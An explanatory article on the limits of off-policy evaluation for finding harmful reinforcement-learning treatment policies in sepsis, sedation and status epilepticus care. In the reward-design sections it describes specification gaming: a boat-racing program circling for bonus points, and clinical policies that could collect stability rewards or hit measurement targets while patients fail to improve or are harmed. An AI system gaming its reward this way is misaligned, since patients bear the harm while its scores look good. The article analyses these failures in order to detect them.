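# Limits of off-policy evaluation for detecting harmful clinical treatment policies

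## Estimating a treatment policy's value from past patient records

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how patients would fare under an untried treatment policy, using the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. A policy is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each possible treatment, for every recorded patient state. In medicine, such policies mostly come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the decisions that earn the highest total score over time.

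A high score does not guarantee good care. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a program scored only on patients' blood pressure might reach its target with excessive doses of medication and cause long-term harm. Anyone judging an evaluation therefore needs to know whether the estimate would have shown that such a policy was harmful.

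### Why the evidence comes from records

The direct way to measure a policy's value would be to treat many patients with it and average the results. But researchers do not want to experiment with patients' lives before they have some evidence that the new policy may beat current practice, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) places trials on patients late in a sequence of steps, after retrospective estimates and after "silent" deployment, in which the policy runs in a hospital but nobody acts on its output. The estimate from records therefore works as a filter, and a harmful policy that passes it moves one step closer to being used on patients.

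Much of the research on intensive care uses MIMIC, a series of public databases from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive care stays of 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. For each stay it includes bedside observations, laboratory results, fluids and drugs given, urine and other outputs, and procedures. It also gives the date of death for patients who died within a year of their last discharge. The database team deliberately left the data uncleaned, and Johnson and colleagues caution that implausible values may remain and that the data reflect the idiosyncrasies of routine practice. Hospital staff recorded the data for patient care and billing, and nobody assigned treatments at random.

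### Sepsis as a decision problem

Sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the patient's organs, is the standard test case. Most of the research concerns two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Fluids can restore blood flow to the organs, but too much fluid strains the body. Vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, also carry risks.

How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, remains an open question. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026) suggest giving patients in septic shock at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. They suggest starting with fluids and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, based on very low-certainty evidence. If blood flow is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg, they allow either liberal or restrictive use of further fluid. Clinicians therefore make different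 choices, which researchers can compare.

Researchers usually divide a hospital stay into four-hour steps to turn it into data for a learning program. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies. Ten used only four-hour steps, two used only one-hour steps, and one used both. The use of four-hour steps goes back to the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy from 2018. Within each step, researchers sort the total fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose into five levels each, which makes 25 combinations. For a four-hour step, Sun and Tang's boundaries work out as follows.

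| Level | Intravenous fluid in four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 mL to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 mL to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

The rest of the vocabulary follows from this set-up. The *state* at step *t*, written $s_t$, is the summary of the patient on which the policy bases its choice, such as vital signs, laboratory values and age. The *action* $a_t$ is one of the 25 dose combinations. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number scored at that step. In most sepsis studies it is zero until the end of the stay, when survival earns, say, +100 and death −100. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the stay, usually with a discount factor γ (at most 1) that shrinks later rewards. The *value* of a policy π is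 the average return patients would have if π treated them:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where *T* is the number of steps in the stay and the subscript π means that the policy chooses every treatment.

The way patient states are defined can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states and learned a policy. They then repeated the clustering from different random starting points and learned new policies from the same patients with the same algorithm. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

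The scale of a value also depends on the scoring. Sun and Tang give 100 for survival and 0 for death and apply no discount in evaluation, so their values can be read as the percentage of patients who survive. The clinicians' value is 94.09. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, the clinicians' value is about 30. Their cohort was sicker, with a mortality of 21%, but most of the gap comes from different rewards and discounting. They give +100 for survival and −100 for death, so 21% mortality produces an average of 79 − 21 = 58, and a discount factor of 0.95 over an average of 13 steps roughly halves that. On their scale, a value of about 50 would mean that nobody dies.

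Every evaluation involves a *behaviour policy* μ, which represents the choices clinicians actually made, and a *target policy* π, which is the learned one. The records contain the treatment each patient received but not the probability that clinicians would have chosen it, so researchers have to estimate μ. Sun and Tang, for example, find the most similar patient states in the data and use the proportion given each treatment as its probability.

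The value of current care is easy to estimate by averaging the recorded patients' returns. Two families of methods estimate the target policy's value. Reweighting methods average the recorded patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatments the target policy would have been more likely to choose. Modelling methods, such as fitted Q-evaluation, estimate from the records how outcomes depend on states and treatments, and use this to calculate the return under the target policy. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two by using reweighted errors to correct a model's prediction.

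### Three assumptions

Whichever estimator is used, an estimate from past patient records equals the policy's true value only under certain assumptions about how the records were generated. In causal inference, these assumptions are called sequential exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

Sequential exchangeability means that the state includes every *confounder*, or shared cause of treatment and outcome. For example, sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that leaves out severity of illness will make the treatment look deadly. The assumption has to hold at every step of the stay, but it may not. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells clinicians to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, with mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs, and allows them to start vasopressors at once in such patients. *Evaluable Language-Model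 Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes each patient by 20 variables, including blood pressure and heart rate but not the appearance of the skin. Whether these variables make up for that omission is a clinical judgement. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, no statistical test can verify that the data include all confounders.

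Positivity requires that clinicians have sometimes given every treatment the target policy uses to patients in the same state. Combinations of state and treatment that occur in the data are said to have *support*. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to sepsis, the resulting policies tended to give minimal treatment to the sickest patients. Clinicians nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data included no comparable patients who went untreated, and so provided no evidence against the idea that withholding treatment might work better. Gottesman and colleagues write, "We cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." Unlike confounding, missing support can be looked for in the data, but the size of a database is a poor guide to whether support exists. Zhao notes that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about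 a rare action in a rare state.

Consistency requires that the recorded treatment is the one the patient received. An entry may record an order but not its delivery, a distinction that Zhao asks every study to report. MIMIC-IV keeps orders, prescriptions and administered medication in separate tables, so a researcher who uses orders or prescriptions will evaluate what clinicians intended, not what patients received. With four-hour steps, a litre of fluid given in twenty minutes and a litre spread evenly over four hours also fall in the same cell of the dose table, although there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

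A violated assumption may not be visible in the result. A hidden confounder, for example, shifts the estimate without widening its confidence interval, because the interval measures only how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of patients.

### What it would mean to detect harm

Suppose more patients would die under a policy than under current care. An evaluation method *detects* this harm if its estimate for the policy is reliably below its estimate for current care, and if it does not also rate good policies this way. In practice, "reliably" means that the whole confidence interval for the difference $V^{\pi} - V^{\mu}$ lies below zero. Without the second condition, a method could catch every harmful policy by giving low estimates to all unfamiliar policies, but those estimates would not distinguish harmful policies from good ones.

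Detecting harm requires more than estimating a policy's average value. One policy in Sun and Tang's comparison has an estimated value of 94.92 on a scale of 100, with a 95% interval from 92.53 to 96.73. That interval looks narrow, but only about 6 in 100 patients die under the clinicians' care. The lower end corresponds to about 7.5 deaths per 100, a quarter more than under current care, and the upper end to 3.3, a little over half as many. The data are therefore compatible with a policy that increases deaths and with one that saves many lives. Zhao also points out that because the value is an average over all patients, extra deaths in a small group can be hidden by extra survivors in a larger one.

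One way to test whether a method can detect harm is to have it evaluate a policy that is clearly bad. Gottesman and colleagues tried two such policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave treatment. Across 50 random splits of the data, the estimates for these policies varied so widely, and their medians were so close to the value of the clinicians' policy, that the comparison supported no firm conclusion.

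The difficulty remains. Pei and colleagues evaluated several policies on 500 MIMIC patients held out from training, using the 25 dose combinations and a terminal reward rescaled to +1 for survival and −1 for death. Some of these policies make a useful test. A random policy gives vasopressors in four out of five steps, whatever the patient's blood pressure. A policy that a neural network learned by imitating the clinicians should score about as well as they do.

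| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation value (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 (0.553 to 0.581) |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 (0.379 to 0.411) |
| Imitation of the clinicians | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 (0.570 to 0.597) |

The doubly robust method fails on the random policy. Its estimated difference from the clinicians is −2.165, but the interval runs from −2.664 to +0.170, which includes zero. The estimated value of the policy, −1.498, is impossible because no patient's return can be lower than −1. After reweighting, the 500 patients provided only as much information as one patient. The method does little better on the imitation policy, which was built to do what clinicians do. The point estimate for this policy is far below the clinicians' value, so a reader who ignored the interval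 would conclude that the policy is harmful.

Fitted Q-evaluation places all three policies as expected, which counts in its favour, but its narrow intervals take the fitted model as given and leave out any error in it. For another policy in the same study, learned in the manner of the AI Clinician, the methods disagree. Fitted Q-evaluation places it above the clinicians (0.646 against 0.567), while the doubly robust point estimate places it far below them (−0.517 against 0.667). As is normal in practice, nobody knows in advance whether this policy is better or worse than the clinicians.

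At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues considered only vasopressor doses and estimated a difference of 0.000 between the random policy and the clinicians' own, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.060. To keep the weights manageable, they had first blended every policy with the clinicians' own. This made the estimate more precise, but the policy they evaluated was milder than random dosing, so the result does not show that the method overlooked random dosing. They also state that none of their values are identified treatment effects or changes in mortality.

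An estimate can miss harm for several unrelated reasons, and the order of checking them matters. The reward comes first, because a harm it leaves out cannot lower the estimate, however many patients the data include. Next comes the sample, meaning the number of patients who effectively contribute to the estimate, and then the model, which fills in outcomes where no patient received the treatment in question. Confounding is fourth, since neither a large sample nor a flexible model removes it. Data preparation is last because its errors affect training and held-out records alike, so good results on held-out patients don't rule them out. The disputed sepsis studies, including the AI Clinician, are the natural place to apply all five checks together. If the checks leave the question open, the remaining option is to test for harm directly.

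## Does the reward count the harm?

If the reward leaves out a harm, two policies that differ only in how much of that harm they cause have the same value, so no estimator can distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

In this invented example, patients have status epilepticus, a seizure or run of seizures that does not stop by itself. Under policy A, the seizures stop in 90 of every 100 patients, and 20 of the 100 die. Under policy B, which uses deep sedation, the seizures stop in 95 and 30 die. The table gives the exact value of each policy under four different rewards.

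| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if the seizures stop | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |
| 1 if the patient survives | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| 1 if the seizures stop, minus 0.3 if the patient dies | 0.84 | 0.86 | B |
| 1 if the seizures stop, minus 1 if the patient dies | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |

With seizure control as the reward, a perfect evaluation ranks policy B higher, even though ten more patients in every hundred die under it. Of every 100 patients under B, 95 stop seizing and 30 die, so at least 25 stop seizing and still die. The reward counts each of them as a complete success.

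A larger sample makes the problem worse. If researchers treated 100 patients under each policy and compared seizure control, the 95% interval for B's advantage would run from about −0.02 to 0.12, and a careful reader would withhold judgement. With 10,000 patients under each policy, the interval would run from about 0.043 to 0.057, and the same reader would choose B.

The penalty for death also has to be large enough to rank the policy with fewer deaths higher. If each death subtracts *w* from the reward, A's value is 0.90 − 0.20*w* and B's is 0.95 − 0.30*w*, so A ranks higher only if *w* is above 0.5. Someone has to choose *w* by deciding how many uncontrolled seizures are as bad as one death, because no statistical method can supply it.

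### Anaesthetic drugs in status epilepticus

Clinicians face a version of this trade-off when they treat status epilepticus. They give a benzodiazepine and then another antiseizure drug. In 20–30% of cases both fail, and the condition is then called *refractory*. Guidelines then recommend a continuous anaesthetic infusion, which puts the patient in a deep coma for 24 to 48 hours. *Anesthetics in status epilepticus* (Fisch, De Stefano et al., 2026) reviews the evidence for this practice, nearly all of which is observational.

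The closest match to the invented example is a comparison of seizure drugs. Fisch and colleagues cite a systematic review of 1,637 patients in which barbiturates failed in 10% of cases, midazolam in 23% and propofol in 42%. Blood pressure fell too low in 82% of patients on barbiturates, against 44% and 40% on the other two drugs. Under a reward for seizure control, barbiturates would rank first despite the low blood pressure. The invented example also had extra deaths, but the review found no significant difference in mortality between the drugs after accounting for the cause of the seizures. *Ketamine use in the refractory and super refractory status epilepticus* (2026) summarises an earlier review of 192 patients with the same pattern. Pentobarbital, a barbiturate, controlled seizures better than midazolam or propofol but caused more low blood pressure, with no difference in deaths or in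 recovery of function.

Altarsha, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic coma in non-convulsive status epilepticus is associated with increased complications*, found more deaths with anaesthetic coma than without it among 283 patients whose seizures caused no prominent movements. Of the 111 whom clinicians put into a coma, 43.2% died in hospital, compared with 22.7% of the others. After weighting the groups to balance age, sex, cause of the seizures and several other factors, the researchers estimated a relative risk of death of 1.86 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.71). Pneumonia and sepsis were also far more common with coma.

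In this cohort, though, a reward for seizure control would also have counted against coma, because seizures ended before discharge in 70.3% of the coma patients and 84.3% of the others. Clinicians tend to reserve coma for the cases that are hardest to treat, which could explain part of both differences. A randomised trial is under way.

Scoring anaesthesia itself as a harm would be the wrong response. Fisch and colleagues describe a cohort of 246 patients in which 53% of those who received anaesthetics earlier than the guidelines advise returned to their previous neurological function, compared with 36% of those who received them on schedule or late. Other studies found no such benefit. If the benefit is real, a reward that deducted points for every hour of sedation would give a good policy a low value.

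### When treatment changes the measurement

In the example so far, we have assumed that the record correctly shows whether the seizures stopped. It may not, because sedatives and paralysing drugs can end the visible convulsions while electrical seizures continue in the brain. Only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, reveals these. According to the 2022 review *Status epilepticus*, continuous EEG is the only way to tell whether treatment has worked in patients on anaesthetic infusions, because most or all of the outward signs disappear.

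Visible signs can mislead even without anaesthesia. The ESETT trial compared three ordinary antiseizure drugs in patients whom benzodiazepines had not helped. It did not require an EEG, but 278 patients had one within 24 hours. According to a summary by UMEM, an emergency medicine teaching site, 102 of these patients counted as clinical successes, but 13 of the 102 were still having electrical seizures or had them again.

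Errors of this kind do little damage to a comparison if they are equally common under both policies. They matter when they depend on the treatment. Let *b* be the average amount by which the record overstates a patient's reward, given the patient's state and treatment. For a single reward at the end of the stay, the value that an evaluation recovers is

$$\tilde{V}^{\pi} = V^{\pi} + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b]$$

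If *b* is the same for everyone, it cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's, but if it grows with the depth of sedation, it favours the policy that sedates more. In the invented example, if 12 of the 95 patients recorded as successes under B are still seizing on EEG, compared with 2 of the 90 under A, the true successes number 83 for B and 88 for A. B is then worse even at stopping seizures, which can't be detected from the recorded successes alone.

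Something similar may have happened in research on pentobarbital. *Does burst-suppression achieve seizure control in refractory status epilepticus?* warns that an earlier review's finding in favour of the drug was biased, because the patients given pentobarbital lacked continuous EEG. Staff would have missed some of their seizures. An evaluator could count only seizures confirmed on EEG, but would then have to decide how to handle all the patients who never had an EEG.

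Paralysing drugs, which clinicians give before inserting a breathing tube, can hide a continuing seizure by stopping the visible convulsions. Succinylcholine wears off quickly, while rocuronium paralyses a patient for about an hour, so comparing short- and longer-acting drugs is one way to test whether hidden seizures do lasting damage. *Neurologic outcomes following intubation with non-depolarizing vs. depolarizing paralytics in status epilepticus* (King, Garcia-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 480 patients. After adjustment, 30.4% of the succinylcholine group needed a higher level of care at discharge than before admission, against 24.4% of the group on longer-acting drugs. The researchers had expected the succinylcholine group to do better, since clinicians would notice continuing seizures sooner. The unadjusted figures were nearly equal, so the result depends on the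 adjustment. The study offers no evidence that longer masking harmed patients, but a reward based on visible convulsions would still miss any seizure that continued during the paralysis.

### A pain reward with and without deaths

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, tested directly what happens when a reward leaves out death. They used 47,144 intensive care stays of 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV and trained two policies to recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The data, the algorithm and the network design were the same for both. Only the reward differed:

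$$r_t = -\,w_p\,\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{p_t}{p_{\max}} \;-\; w_m\,\mathbb{1}[t = T-1]\;m$$

Here $p_t$ is the patient's reported pain in hour *t*, $p_{\max}$ is the top of the pain scale and *T* is the number of hours in the stay. The last term applies only in the final hour, and *m* is 1 if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. The researchers set $w_m$ to zero for the pain-only policy and to ten times $w_p$ for the joint policy. Under the joint policy's reward, the penalty for a death is therefore ten times the penalty for an entire stay at maximum pain, before discounting.

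The pain-only reward omits the variable *m*. An off-policy evaluation with that reward would estimate average pain, and the number of deaths could double without changing the result. Pain is also hard to measure in heavily sedated patients, who may be unable to report it.

For each stay in a held-out fifth of the data, Romero-Hernández and Camara calculated how closely each policy's recommended doses agreed with the doses clinicians gave, then correlated this agreement with outcomes. They did not estimate either policy's value. Closer agreement was associated with *higher* mortality for the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of +0.119) but lower mortality for the joint policy (−0.316). It was also associated with less pain for both policies, more strongly for the joint one, so there was no sign that taking deaths into account had reduced pain relief.

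The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioid and less propofol than the clinicians gave, while the joint policy moved towards less opioid and more sustained propofol. Neither policy received diagnoses as input, so both must have responded to signs of these illnesses in the hourly measurements.

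The training penalised departures from the clinicians' doses, so both policies stayed close to those doses on average. A reviewer who checked only average agreement would have passed both.

This pattern would be expected if the pain-only policy reached its target by harmful means, but it does not establish that. The correlations are modest, and Romero-Hernández and Camara describe them as associations that confounding could explain. Agreement is also weak evidence by itself, because a policy trained on survival will tend to copy the doses given to patients who lived, whether or not those doses helped them. The researchers leave off-policy evaluation to future work. An obvious first step would be to estimate mortality under the pain-only policy.

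### Rewards for stability

Death is a single event at the end of a stay, so it gives a learning program little guidance about individual doses. Many researchers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, for example for stable vital signs, but these can backfire. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which a program received extra points for hitting green blocks along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly and never finished the race. It satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming.

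Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that stability rewards invite the same behaviour in intensive care. Suppose a patient earns one point for every stable hour. A patient who stays stable without improving for 100 hours earns 100 points, while one who recovers and leaves after 40 hours earns 40. Xu and colleagues propose rewarding changes in a health score instead, minus a penalty for the doses used. Ignoring discounting and doses, a patient whose score stays at 0.5 then earns nothing, and one who improves from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4. The total a patient can earn this way depends on how sick they were on arrival, which creates a confounding problem.

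Xu and colleagues had a language model write candidate reward functions, then added up each reward over the recorded stays of patients whom clinicians had treated. They correlated the totals with an outcome score and with an efficiency score, which measures improvement in the patient's condition minus a penalty for dose. Rewards that simply combined the final outcome with stability bonuses often did well on the outcome score and badly on efficiency. The researchers conclude that a policy would collect the bonuses by keeping patients in "a safe but non-improving state". They inferred this from the rewards, and nobody observed a policy doing it to patients. The outcome score has a similar flaw. As written, its formula gives credit for every hour in which a patient's organ-failure score stays close to its level on admission, so a patient who improves markedly loses credit.

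The dose penalty addresses a different danger, that a policy will use intensive treatment to improve a patient's measurements while the patient's condition worsens. Policies trained on conventional rewards recommended higher doses than those trained on the new one. Xu and colleagues did not measure long-term toxicity, so it is unknown whether the higher doses would have harmed anyone.

The researchers ran an off-policy evaluation using weighted importance sampling. For sepsis, the clinicians' value was −54.50. A policy trained only on survival reached −45.34, one trained on organ-failure scores −13.12, and the best of the new policies −12.37. The headline claim of a 77.3% improvement over clinicians comes from the last figure. All these values are based on a single reward function written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, so the improvement is a gain in that reward, not a reduction in deaths.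 For the same reason, the survival-trained policy's poor score is not evidence that it would save fewer lives. To compare survival, the researchers would have had to run the evaluation again with survival as the reward.

### Scoring one policy on several outcomes

An evaluator does not have to use the reward that trained the policy. They can separately estimate deaths, seizures on EEG, low blood pressure and discharge home for the same policy. With importance sampling, this takes almost no extra work because the weights depend on the treatments, not the outcome. Fitted Q-evaluation requires a new model for each outcome. In the invented example, a second evaluation for survival would immediately reveal the harm from policy B.

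*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) evaluates six learning methods in this way on MIMIC-IV, scoring them on mortality and length of stay and shifting the weight between the two in steps of 0.1. One method, behaviour cloning, only imitates the clinicians, so its policy does not change with the weights, and any change in its value comes from the reward.

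| Weight on mortality | Weight on length of stay | Weighted importance sampling (interval width) | Fitted Q-evaluation (interval width) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.904 (0.005) | 0.601 (0.001) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 (0.393) | 0.565 (0.002) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.045 (0.824) | 0.529 (0.003) |

Under importance sampling, the same policy looks excellent on length of stay and terrible on mortality. Weighting the two outcomes equally gives a score of 0.475, which would have hidden both results. But the mortality estimate of 0.045 is hardly usable, because its interval is about 160 times as wide as the one for length of stay. Since the policy imitates clinicians, the low value probably reflects a failure of the estimate rather than a lethal policy. Fitted Q-evaluation shows only a mild decline. For most of the policies whose estimates vary with the weights, the importance-sampling intervals widen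 as mortality, the most important outcome, gets more weight.

Unless it treats deaths separately, a reward for shorter hospital stays can favor a policy under which patients die sooner, because death ends a stay.

Evaluating several outcomes can reveal only the harms that somebody thought to list and that the hospital recorded. Bansal and Sharma, for example, have no measure of disability. A long list of outcomes can also produce false alarms. With 20 outcomes and a 95% interval for the difference in each, about one interval would exclude zero by chance even if the two policies were identical. Evaluators can limit these false alarms by choosing the outcomes in advance and saying which would be serious enough to stop a policy.

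### Survival as the reward

A policy can improve a blood pressure reading or keep a patient quiet without making the patient healthier, but it can't easily improve survival that way. Using survival as the reward reverses the ranking in the invented example, though it still misses a good deal of harm.

The reward takes no account of how patients live afterwards. King and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between the two kinds of paralysing drug, but the adjusted need for care at discharge did differ. An evaluation of deaths alone would have rated the drugs as equivalent. The need for care at discharge is a rough proxy for later disability, but King and colleagues cite earlier work in which it correlated at 0.71 with a standard disability scale three months later. Altarsha and colleagues had no data on long-term function or cognition, so no method of evaluation could recover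 those outcomes from their records.

Measured survival also depends on when the record ends. If 10 of policy B's 30 deaths happened after discharge from intensive care and the evaluator counted only deaths before discharge, B would appear to have the same mortality as A. The cut-off is contested, including in sepsis research. Xu and colleagues use deaths in intensive care for their survival reward, arguing that a policy cannot be held responsible for what happens 60 days after discharge and might wrongly learn that discharging patients is bad. This is a reasonable concern about training but a weaker reason to evaluate the finished policy the same way, because an evaluator wants to know whether patients died, and MIMIC-IV includes deaths after discharge. Romero-Hernández and Camara follow patients for 30 days. A longer period captures more delayed harm but also more deaths unrelated to the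 treatment.

Some deaths follow a decision to stop treatment. Altarsha and colleagues could classify 73 of the 87 deaths in their cohort. Among patients who were not put into an anaesthetic coma, 30 of 34 deaths followed the withdrawal or limitation of life support. Among those who were, 19 of 39 did, and the other 20 patients died of complications during full intensive care. The same reward of −1 therefore covers quite different events, and their proportions depend partly on the wishes of patients and families and on the hospital's habits.

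### Harm to a subgroup

Even when the reward is complete and measured without error, the evaluation averages it over all patients, which can hide harm to some of them. In another invented example, 800 of 1,000 patients have convulsive seizures and 200 have nonconvulsive ones. Under current care, 20% of each group die. A new policy gives everyone anaesthetics early. Mortality falls to 15% in the convulsive group, which means 40 fewer deaths, and rises to 30% in the nonconvulsive group, which means 20 more. Overall mortality drops from 20% to 18%, so an exact evaluation of survival favours the new policy.

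The numbers are made up, but this could realistically happen. Fisch and colleagues conclude that anaesthetics are easiest to justify in refractory convulsive seizures and in nonconvulsive seizures with coma. In patients who remain conscious, the risks may outweigh the benefits. The pain-only policy of Romero-Hernández and Camara is also a concern, because it departed further from the clinicians' dosing for patients with a greater burden of other illnesses, and the average hardly showed these departures.

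The remedy is to estimate the value separately for each group that might react differently, which requires a record of who belongs to which group. Romero-Hernández and Camara could examine patients with many other illnesses only because they went back to the diagnoses assigned after discharge, which neither policy had used.

Checking for harm in each group also requires enough patients in each group. In the invented example, the new policy raises mortality in the smaller group by ten percentage points. If researchers could observe 200 such patients under each policy, the 95% interval for that increase would run from about 2 to 18 points. With 100 under each policy, the interval would include zero. These figures assume every patient received the treatment the policy recommends, which is rarely true of past records.

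## Importance sampling: how many patients the estimate rests on

Importance sampling, the basic reweighting method, relies on patients whose recorded treatments match the target policy's. The more the policy differs from what clinicians usually did, the fewer such patients the records contain. An evaluation that begins with thousands of patients can depend in the end on a few dozen, or on one, and can then miss a large rise in deaths.

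### From matching patients to weights

Suppose clinicians treat 100 patients in the same state, giving a drug to 80 and withholding it from 20, and 14 of those 20 survive. The target policy would withhold the drug from everyone. That would make five times as many patients untreated, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each treated patient a weight of 0. Estimated survival under this policy is 5 × 14 / 100, or 70%.

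A hospital stay involves many such decisions. If π chooses the treatments, the probability that a stay unfolds exactly as recorded is

$$P_{\pi} = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $p(s_0)$ is the chance that a patient arrives in state $s_0$, and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the chance that the patient moves to the next state after the treatment. If clinicians choose, μ replaces π and everything else stays the same. Dividing one probability by the other cancels every term that describes the illness and leaves only the treatment choices:

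$$w = \frac{P_{\pi}}{P_{\mu}} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This cancellation is the method's main advantage, because nobody has to model how patients respond to treatment. But *w* is a product, so it can become very large or fall to zero. If the policy in the example withheld the drug at each of 13 steps, and clinicians did so 20% of the time at each step, a stay without the drug would have a weight of $5^{13}$, about 1.2 billion. If the policy is *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same treatment in the same state, a single disagreement with the clinicians sets the weight of the whole stay to zero.

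### Ordinary, per-decision and weighted estimates

Suppose there are *n* stays, and stay *i* has weight $w_i$ and return $G_i$. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the product of the ratios up to and including step *t*. The three common estimates are

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i G_i$$

$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\rho_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}$$

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

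If μ is known, the ordinary estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples of patients would equal the true value. Any single estimate can still be very far from that value, because it can depend heavily on whether the sample happens to include one stay with a very large weight.

The per-decision estimate multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later treatments cannot affect an earlier reward. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay, as they might for a policy that controls blood sugar. In most sepsis studies the only reward comes at the end, so it is still multiplied by every ratio and the method helps little. When Gottesman and colleagues used per-decision weights on sepsis, the spread of the estimates was many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100.

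The weighted estimate, WIS, divides by the sum of the weights, so it always lies within the range of the returns in the records. It has some bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return. For a policy that gives every treatment some probability, this return is on average the value of the clinicians' policy. An estimate that depends on very few patients is therefore biased towards the value of current care, which makes a harmful policy look less harmful than it is.

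Stays of different lengths cause a further problem, because their weights are products of different numbers of ratios. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used a "per-horizon" version that computes a weighted estimate for each length of stay, then averages the estimates according to how common each length is. This stops short stays from outweighing long ones. But the frequency of each length comes from the clinicians' patients, and a policy that killed patients early or kept them in intensive care longer would change those frequencies.

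### The size of the effective sample

The standard measure of how many patients an estimate depends on is the effective sample size, from a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size (ESS) is 100. If one of them has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the ESS is about 4.

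Gottesman and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of patients with nonzero weights. This number is never smaller than Kish's effective sample size and is usually larger, so their figures tend to overstate how many patients the estimate rests on.

Suppose a policy is deterministic and clinicians choose its treatment 70% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that they do so at all 13 steps of a stay is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%, so about 37 of 3,855 patients would receive the policy's treatment throughout.

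Gottesman and colleagues grouped the measurements of 19,275 sepsis patients into 750 states, learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average over 50 random splits, only 25 test patients had a non-zero weight. They then tried the deterministic policy closest to the clinicians' practice, which always picks the clinicians' most common treatment for the patient's state. Even with that policy, only 167 test patients had a non-zero weight.

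What can 25 patients reveal? Mortality in this cohort was 21%, so the standard error of a mortality estimate from 25 equally weighted patients is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{25}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends roughly 16 points either side. A policy that raised mortality from 21% to 31% would typically produce an interval that still includes 21%. An evaluator would catch this rise, ten extra deaths in every hundred patients, only about one time in five. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 255 patients, more than even the policy closest to the clinicians provides.

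A margin of 5 points gives only an even chance of detecting a 5-point rise, so a careful evaluator would want more patients than that margin requires. The table shows how many patients are needed for an 80% chance that the interval excludes the current 21%. The last column shows how often clinicians would have to agree with a deterministic policy at each of 13 steps for that many of the 3,855 patients to remain.

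| Extra deaths per 100 patients | Effective patients needed | Agreement needed at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 140 | 78% |
| 5 | about 550 | 86% |
| 2 | about 3,300 | 99% |

These are best cases because they treat the current mortality as known exactly and assume that the matching patients are as ill as everyone else. A policy that clinicians already follow 99% of the time also has little room to improve on current care.

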